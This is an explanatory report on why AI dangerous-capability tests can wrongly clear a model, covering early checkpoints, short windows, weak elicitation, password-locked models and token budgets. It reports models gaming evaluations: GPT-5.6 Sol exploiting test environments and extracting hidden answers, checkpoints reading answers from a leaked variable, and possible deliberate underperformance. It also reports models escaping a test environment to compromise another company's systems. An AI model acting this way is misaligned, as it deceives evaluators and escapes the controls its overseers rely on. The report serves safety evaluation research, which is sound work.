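# Early checkpoints, short testing windows and weak elicitation: how AI capability tests can wrongly clear a model

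## What does it mean to clear a model, and how can a clearance be false?

Dangerous-capability testing checks, usually before release, whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve leading AI companies each published a safety framework, a policy that promises safeguards or pauses depending on what the company's models can do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for a rule that if a model reaches a certain level of risk, the company must have protections of matching strength in place, and if it cannot supply them, it must stop developing or deploying until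 it can.

The "if" half of the rule is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger measures. A developer clears a model when it decides that the model has not crossed a threshold. The clearance is false if the model does have the capability that the threshold describes. A developer can run every test it planned, read the scores honestly and still clear a model wrongly.

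### One threshold in plain words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the area, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is judged against what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten security around the model itself, and must add safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access.

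The threshold for Critical is much higher. The model would have to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A High rating in biology can delay a release but does not trigger that promise.

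### From checkpoint to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its path from training to release is unusually well documented. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The early stages teach a model to predict text, and post-training then changes how it behaves. Reinforcement learning taught Astra to reason at length before answering, and safety training taught it to refuse many requests in biology and cybersecurity. What a checkpoint can do, and what it will agree to do, therefore depends on when the developer saved it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers may learn little from a benchmark about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The checkpoint that users receive is called the release version, and it may not be the one that testers had.

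A model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. To measure what a model can do rather than what it is willing to do, developers test a helpful-only version, a variant without refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used one in its own tests and gave one to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio is an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. Others are METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A helpful-only version can score lower than the standard model. On a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein called SHP2, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

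Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of the work is building a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser, they ran it in the company's standard coding scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subordinate copies working in parallel. Testers also give models repeated attempts, and often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in a software reverse-engineering test, against 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

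A success sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but a failure does not set an upper bound, however hard testers tried, because better prompting or a longer run might have succeeded. OpenAI describes its own results for Astra as a lower bound for this reason. In biology, it also estimated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, where 80% was the warning level, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. The adjustment raised the number of High-level biology tests on which Astra passed the warning level from two of four to three. OpenAI calls such adjusted figures a conservative upper bound, which is right as far as refusals go, but they don't account for how much better elicitation might have improved the answers Astra did give.

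The scores then go to a committee. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders. It receives a report comparing the automated test results with "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company set in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the real threshold. Under the framework, the group can find that the model has crossed the real threshold, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for deeper investigation. It can also weigh other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

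OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High but not Critical in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement, so the model shipped with two clearances. The self-improvement clearance rested partly on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, on which Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold. Such a clearance covers one model and may not hold for the next. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI rated the successor High in the same category.

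According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) first got access to that successor on October 26, gave preliminary findings on October 30 and issued its final report on November 13, four days before release. The model changed during that time. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model will help slip dangerous sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the external filters off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The update changed safeguards, not capability, but it shows how much a model's measured behaviour can change in the last weeks before launch.

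### Where a clearance goes wrong

Sometimes the threshold itself is in the wrong place. In 2025 a critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the High threshold for cybersecurity depends on a model "automating" attacks, when AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it can do that. Stelling and colleagues found a more general version of the problem. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Better testing cannot fix a badly placed threshold, because a model correctly found to be below it could still be dangerous.

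A test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, reports two contrasting results. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Anyone who treats the protocol score as a measure of the ability to produce a virus will overestimate the danger. Bad tests can also underestimate danger, and sometimes the direction of the error is hard to determine. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test partly because it graded answers against another model's predictions rather than laboratory measurements. The company also dropped a protein-binding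 test after some interim checkpoints inferred the number of correct answers to each question from a variable name left in the test environment.

A clearance can also be false when the threshold is sensible and the test is fair, but the testers run it on a weaker model than the one released or put too little effort into it. The rest of this report is about this error. It is sometimes hard to distinguish from a badly chosen test (an exam that allows no tools could count as either), but a workable criterion is whether the same test would have produced a higher score if the testers had run it on the release version with more effort.

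Three practices lead to it, and all of them tend to push the score down:

- **Early checkpoint.** The developer tests a version saved before training has finished, then releases a later one that can do more.
- **Short window.** Testers get days for work that needs weeks, or stop a run before the model has had time to succeed.
- **Weak elicitation.** Testers use poor prompts, few tools, too few attempts or a version that refuses, and the model scores below what a determined user could get from it. The name for this result is under-elicitation.

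CSIS treats it as common knowledge that a model's performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's skill. In the browser test described in the Astra system card, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. The build it exploited turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. UK AISI, which examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis and that it had not completed the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

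### What a false clearance does to a promise to pause

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows what happens when tests fail to clear a model. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the largest training run OpenAI had planned, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had made the finding a formal designation and delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

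Some of the measures followed directly from the evaluations, but the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI dates its requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools to the August 7 finding. It attributes a two-week pause in some frontier training to an incident it disclosed in July, in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

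Suppose the evaluators had tested a weaker checkpoint that week or stopped sooner, and the scores had fallen below the threshold. OpenAI would have had no finding to act on. A false clearance lets a company proceed without formally breaking its promise to pause, because the condition for pausing is never recorded as met. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that tested a model, saw a low score and released it has arguably followed its framework, unless the framework also specifies how thorough the testing must be.

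How much damage weak testing does depends on where the developer puts the burden of proof. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule the capability out, and it treats the model as High in biology as a precaution. Under a rule like that, a middling score from a hurried test can still lead to safeguards. If a developer instead waits for proof that the model has the capability, every weakness in the testing makes release more likely. Even a correct finding would not guarantee a pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as halting development.

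A false clearance can also carry over to later models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one the company has cleared of High capability ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common kind of assessment in which a developer accepts a new model because it is broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. If the older model's clearance was false, the newer model can pass this comparison and still have the dangerous capability.

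## Why do these practices push the result toward "not crossed"?

Testers looking for a dangerous capability try prompts, tools and scaffolds until some combination gets the model through the task or they run out of time. A success therefore sets a lower bound on capability, while a failure shows only that the methods they tried did not work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as a limit that more thorough testing cannot remove. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance.

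A developer that clears a model is claiming an upper bound, that the capability lies below the threshold, but the tests supply lower bounds. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test results as a lower bound, as OpenAI later did for Astra, but still rules out Critical capability in cybersecurity because Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the software projects OpenAI tried. When it announced the model, OpenAI limited the finding to "the conditions tested" and gave the remaining uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

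The error tends toward "not crossed" because testers record the best result from the methods they tried, while a determined user can get the best result from all the methods open to users. If users can do everything the testers did and more, then, luck aside, the testers' best result can at most equal the users' best. Fewer days, tools or attempts can only lower the recorded best or leave it unchanged. Testers may do better than users if they have something users lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model, and most of the hope for a real upper bound depends on such advantages.

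Testers can also argue for an upper bound on a model's capabilities by showing that it fails at something easier. If building a certain weapon requires a simpler step that the model cannot manage, the model presumably cannot build the weapon. According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), this argument works only if the simpler step is necessary, with no unanticipated way around it. The testers must also have elicited the simpler skill properly, so the original elicitation problem remains in a milder form.

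The method stops working as models improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR got no bound. METR still judged Mythos 5 likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the trend of earlier models, and Anthropic had shared a small amount of supporting evidence. METR added that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

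### What goes into a score

A simple sum helps to keep the sources of error apart:

> measured score = reachable capability − checkpoint gap − elicitation gap + inflation + noise

Reachable capability is the score a determined user could get from the release version with the tools, money and months available to them. The threshold applies to this score, which nobody observes directly.

The checkpoint gap is the release version's best reachable score minus the best reachable score of the checkpoint that testers had. It is usually positive because later training tends to add capability, but it can be negative.

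The elicitation gap is the best score the tested checkpoint could reach minus the score the testers' own methods would give on average. It includes every form of weak elicitation, including refusals. A short testing window has no separate term because it acts through the other terms. Testers with less time do less to improve the scaffold, and they may have to start on an unfinished checkpoint to report before launch. They also complete fewer runs, which adds noise.

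Inflation is anything that raises a model's score without raising its capability, such as having seen the answers during training. Noise is random variation, which raises a score about as often as it lowers it.

Repeating a test reduces the noise but doesn't close the gaps. A team that runs a weak scaffold a thousand times will measure very precisely what the model can do with that scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, likewise argues that a published capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation conditions.

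Clearing a model is correct only if the two gaps together, minus any inflation and good luck, are smaller than the margin by which its score missed the threshold. That margin can be small. One of the three tests that OpenAI uses for the Critical threshold in biology has a model predict how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, so a net gap of 0.071 would have been enough for it to reach the threshold on that test. Sol also scored below the thresholds on the other two tests, and OpenAI did not base its decision on any single test.

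Together, the checkpoint gap and the elicitation gap can lead a developer to wrongly clear a model, even when neither gap would do so alone. In an illustrative case, a model has a reachable score of 60 and the threshold is 50. A checkpoint gap of 7 alone would lower the measured score to 53, and an elicitation gap of 8 alone would lower it to 52, so in either case the developer would correctly find that the model has crossed the threshold. With both gaps, the measured score is 45 and the developer clears the model. A reviewer who looked at each practice separately might reasonably have called each one tolerable. The gaps are also likely to occur together, since a rushed launch can produce both.

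Adding up gaps that researchers measured in separate experiments will not necessarily give the right total, though, because a good scaffold may supply part of what later training would have added.

### Three illustrative calculations

*Fixable failures.* Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of tasks, and its testers read the transcripts of the failed runs and judge that 70% of the failures came from faults they could fix, such as a tool that crashed or an answer in the wrong format. (The 70% is testers' estimate for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model; the other figures are hypothetical.) Fixable failures then make up 49% of all tasks. If the testers turn half of those into successes, the success rate rises by 24.5 points to 54.5%. With a threshold of 50%, this moves the result from clearly below the threshold to above it, although the model itself hasn't changed.

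The result is sensitive to the inputs. Testers would need to fix about 41% of the fixable failures to reach a score of 50%, and if only 40% of the failures were fixable, fixing half of them would raise the score to just 44%. So it matters a lot whether anyone reads the transcripts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small samples partly for this reason. When a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops an agent, a person can clear the obstacle, which is practical for a handful of tasks but not for hundreds.

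*Repeated attempts.* If a model has a 15% chance of success each time it tries a task, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so it has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who reports the average of single attempts will record 15%, which understates how likely a user who can keep trying is to succeed.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they are not. If the 15% is an average over tasks, and the model always solves 15 tasks in a hundred and never the rest, ten attempts still give 15%. If it has a 30% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, ten attempts give about 49%. Real results tend to be mixed in this way. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model averaged 28% success on eleven long attack scenarios, solving seven of them and never solving the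 other four.

Extra attempts also help some attackers more than others, because an attacker must be able to recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Both are often possible with software exploits, which helps to explain an example that Barnett and Thiergart cite, in which GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of flaws to 71% with a new scaffold and 100% with several attempts. Failures are harder to tolerate in laboratory work, where a failed culture can waste weeks. OpenAI scores one of its web-attack tests on single attempts, partly because defenders look for attacks repeated at scale. That choice is defensible for measuring stealth, but it understates how often a patient attacker would succeed against an unmonitored target.

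*No successes at all.* If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, testers using the usual 95% confidence level can rule out only true success rates above about 14%. At that rate, 20 straight failures would happen 5% of the time. By the previous calculation, a model that succeeds 14% of the time would still give a user at least one success in ten independent attempts about 78% of the time.

Actual samples can be smaller than 20. Irregular ran Sol on nine challenges in its hardest category and recorded no successes, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 28% on challenges of that kind. UK AISI gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network with extra security. It never finished, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. To bring the limit down to 1%, testers would need 299 failures in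 a row, which isn't feasible when each run takes a day. These limits account only for noise in the results of the model as those testers ran it, so any elicitation gap would add to them.

### When testers can stand in for users

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's absolute capability, but to rule out misuse risk, a developer needs only a bound on what the likely misusers could get from the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how a developer could establish one. The developer picks a measure of harm, builds a proxy task, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm. A team of hired attackers does the elicitation in place of the real ones. The bound holds if the team is at least as dangerous as the real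 attackers, which the developer judges by comparing the two groups' labour and skill.

Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model and be more skilled than them. The team could not match the whole open-source community, but it can read whatever that community publishes, just as the terrorists can, so it should be able to keep up with the terrorists.

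Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, because testers can have a helpful-only version and the right to fine-tune it, while the public gets a monitored service. But in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or under-elicited models. They also note that testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that testers could struggle to match a state, whose abilities are secret.

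Developers have more computing power than most users, but users have more time and far more people. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards. That effort tested safeguards rather than capabilities, but few attackers could pay for anything like it. Testing before release lasts days or weeks and involves a few teams, whereas a model may stay in use for months. During that time, its users may include specialists with knowledge the testers lacked, and they may have scaffolds that nobody had written when testing ended.

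Redwood deals with the last problem by limiting its argument to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Since surroundings do change, the developer has to repeat the tests as tools improve. It can act on a bad result only while the model remains on its own servers, because it cannot take back published weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that restricting access is a rational hedge if a provider cannot bound what outsiders with better tools or more computing power will elicit.

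This reasoning suits a threshold like OpenAI's High level in biology, which concerns help to novices. It is much weaker for thresholds about what a model might do on its own initiative, because the comparison with human attackers no longer applies and testers have to get close to the model's true limit. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers have done so.

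A model may also perform better in use than in the test because something in real use brings the behaviour out, which Redwood Research treats as a separate problem. One possible cause is that even a helpful-only version may keep some aversion to harmful tasks. A model may also imitate how people work when a less human strategy, such as checking its score more often, would work better. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Fine-tuning on the task can remove much of this underperformance, but good demonstrations are expensive, and the people who write them may not know the model's best strategy. Models might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators now test for separately.

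### What pushes a score up

Other errors can make a measured score overstate what a model can do. The most familiar cause is leaked questions. If a test has been on the internet, a model may have learned its answers in training. To avoid this, OpenAI built one of its laboratory tests from protocols that its experts had used themselves and that are not online. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, includes such contamination among the problems that can make practical performance look better than it is. It also cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous capability the tests missed.

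Final safety training can make the checkpoint gap negative. On the laboratory-knowledge test with the 80% warning level, GPT-5.4 scored 65% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals and 83.8% after. Testing the model before it learned to refuse would probably have shown more capability than an ordinary user could get from the release version. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that knowledge scores alone overstate risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them. Whether the higher figure is an overestimate depends on how well the refusals hold, since a determined user may find a way around them. A capability threshold should also count what the model knows, even if it refuses to share it.

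There is no reason to expect inflation to cancel the gaps, because contamination mostly affects published question sets, while scaffolds and running time matter most on long tasks with tools. Testers can also find inflation more easily, since cheating usually leaves evidence in the transcript and a strategy that nobody tried does not.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who find cheating do not always know what to do about it. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a suite of software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in hours of a human expert's time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

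OpenAI had given METR Sol's final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, so an early checkpoint was not the problem. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

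| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting a forbidden shortcut as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval was so wide. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the 270-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond the longest task. The lowest figure put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6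 and behind Claude Mythos, and the highest was more than twenty times as large. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and it noted that scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It reached this conclusion because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

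Some independent evidence supports trusting the trend more than any single reading. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore a fair guide to what a typical new model can do, but a poor guide to a model that departs from it, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch. The benchmark scores came from the developer and are subject to the same gaps as any others.

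METR's published conclusion also concerns only the Critical threshold. OpenAI made the more demanding judgement that Sol was below High, and its own tests covered debugging, model training and similar work. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It also says that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

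## How much capability can weak elicitation hide?

The elicitation gap is hard to measure because nobody knows a model's best reachable score. Some researchers get around this by training a model to hide a capability whose level they already know, then checking how much of it standard methods recover. Others take ordinary models, change only the prompts, tools, running time or number of attempts, and record how much the score changes.

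### Models that hide a known capability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that do well only if the prompt contains a password. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to the prompts it receives, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would elicit good answers. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. Testers who don't know the right prompt see only the capabilities the model exhibits.

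For coding problems, the training had three steps, followed by the test itself:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek on GPT-4's solutions, so that it produced strong answers.
2. They trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate those answers. Its imitations were real attempts at the problems, but poor ones.
3. They went back to the original DeepSeek model and trained it on both sets: strong answers for prompts with the password, weak answers for prompts without it.
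4. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

They did much the same for mathematics, for explaining faults in code, and for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well except on code critiques, where the model never got back to the score it reached with the password. Where answers were long, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

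The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its true level, no matter how many examples it saw. Evaluators of a frontier model may have the same problem if their best demonstrations come from an older model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that at least one developer's safety report relied on such demonstrations.

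If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers kept the best 64 answers and trained on them, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that it seldom produced a good one to learn from.

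These models were a poor test of prompting, because the researchers had not tried to protect the lock against jailbreaks. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on standard password-locked models and on a tougher kind made with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations, in this case whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' hidden capability. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they have the access.

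A planted capability is probably easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on strong answers to the same kind of task they later tested, which may have made the strong behaviour easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Evaluators of a real model also lack the target score that the researchers had, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning has recovered all of the capability or only part of it. The experiments also didn't test how much a model could gain from new tools or a better scaffold.

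### Early estimates: 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the main question was how much people could improve a finished model without repeating its expensive training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares fourteen techniques on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and a technique raises its score to p\*. If reaching p\* without the technique would have taken training compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

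Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Having a second model choose the best of 100 candidate answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the running cost. The estimate for agent scaffolds was above 10, but it came from a single comparison on a set of short programming problems, between basic prompting and an agent called LATS, which cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues did not have enough data to calculate a gain for the other two scaffolds they analysed.

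The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are lower bounds, and a gain on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to others. Developers have also since built some of these techniques into their models. A model that reasons at length before answering already gets much of the benefit of step-by-step prompting, so testers can't expect to gain it again.

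METR (2024) ran experiments on 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, system administration, research questions and estimation. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after. METR puts the improvement at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then tried to improve the agent itself by changing its prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a competently post-trained model is hard for outsiders to improve dramatically. The gain may still have been real, and METR expected that substantial further improvement was possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service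 and had not tried many obvious techniques. The tasks also didn't test dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI's training might have left more room for improvement.

It was much easier to elicit capabilities poorly. Two popular open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold when running the same model.

### Longer runs

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A tester in early 2024 could therefore stop there and miss very little of a model's capability. By late 2025, this was no longer true for hacking tasks.

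UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, using far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

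AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, that would require a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Actual runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of an evaluator's bill comes from repeating such runs over many tasks, which an attacker with a single target doesn't need to do.

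Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls as a larger budget produces more successes, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. This is a sensible way to spend testing money, but the budget with the lowest cost per success does not show the most a model can do, and someone who badly wants a result may pay for a much larger one.

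UK AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, explains why small token budgets hide so much capability. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often matter most for a capability threshold. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours.

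Part of that difference may come from the method. AISI calculated the low-budget results from long runs, counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded by the cut-off. An agent told at the start that it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently.

AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI first estimated would take an expert 14 hours and later about 20. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill needed from the person running the model. No model finished the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a second simulation, of an industrial control system, even the best models completed an average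 of fewer than two of the seven steps.

Larger budgets do not always help, even in cybersecurity. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit barely changed its success rate, apparently because the model was using tokens without getting closer to a solution. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive test, in which agents investigate an attack from security records.

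### More attempts, with or without an answer key

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared several of these methods in one experiment. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit any number of answers within a run. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

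The table gives the average gain in percentage points from three changes: giving the model a larger token budget than testers usually allow, letting it submit more than one answer, and splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs. With the split budget, a task counted as solved if any run solved it. The gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Repeated answers | Ten shorter runs |
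|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M, 10M | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K, 5M | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M, 10M | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M, 30M | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) | 16K, 10M | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

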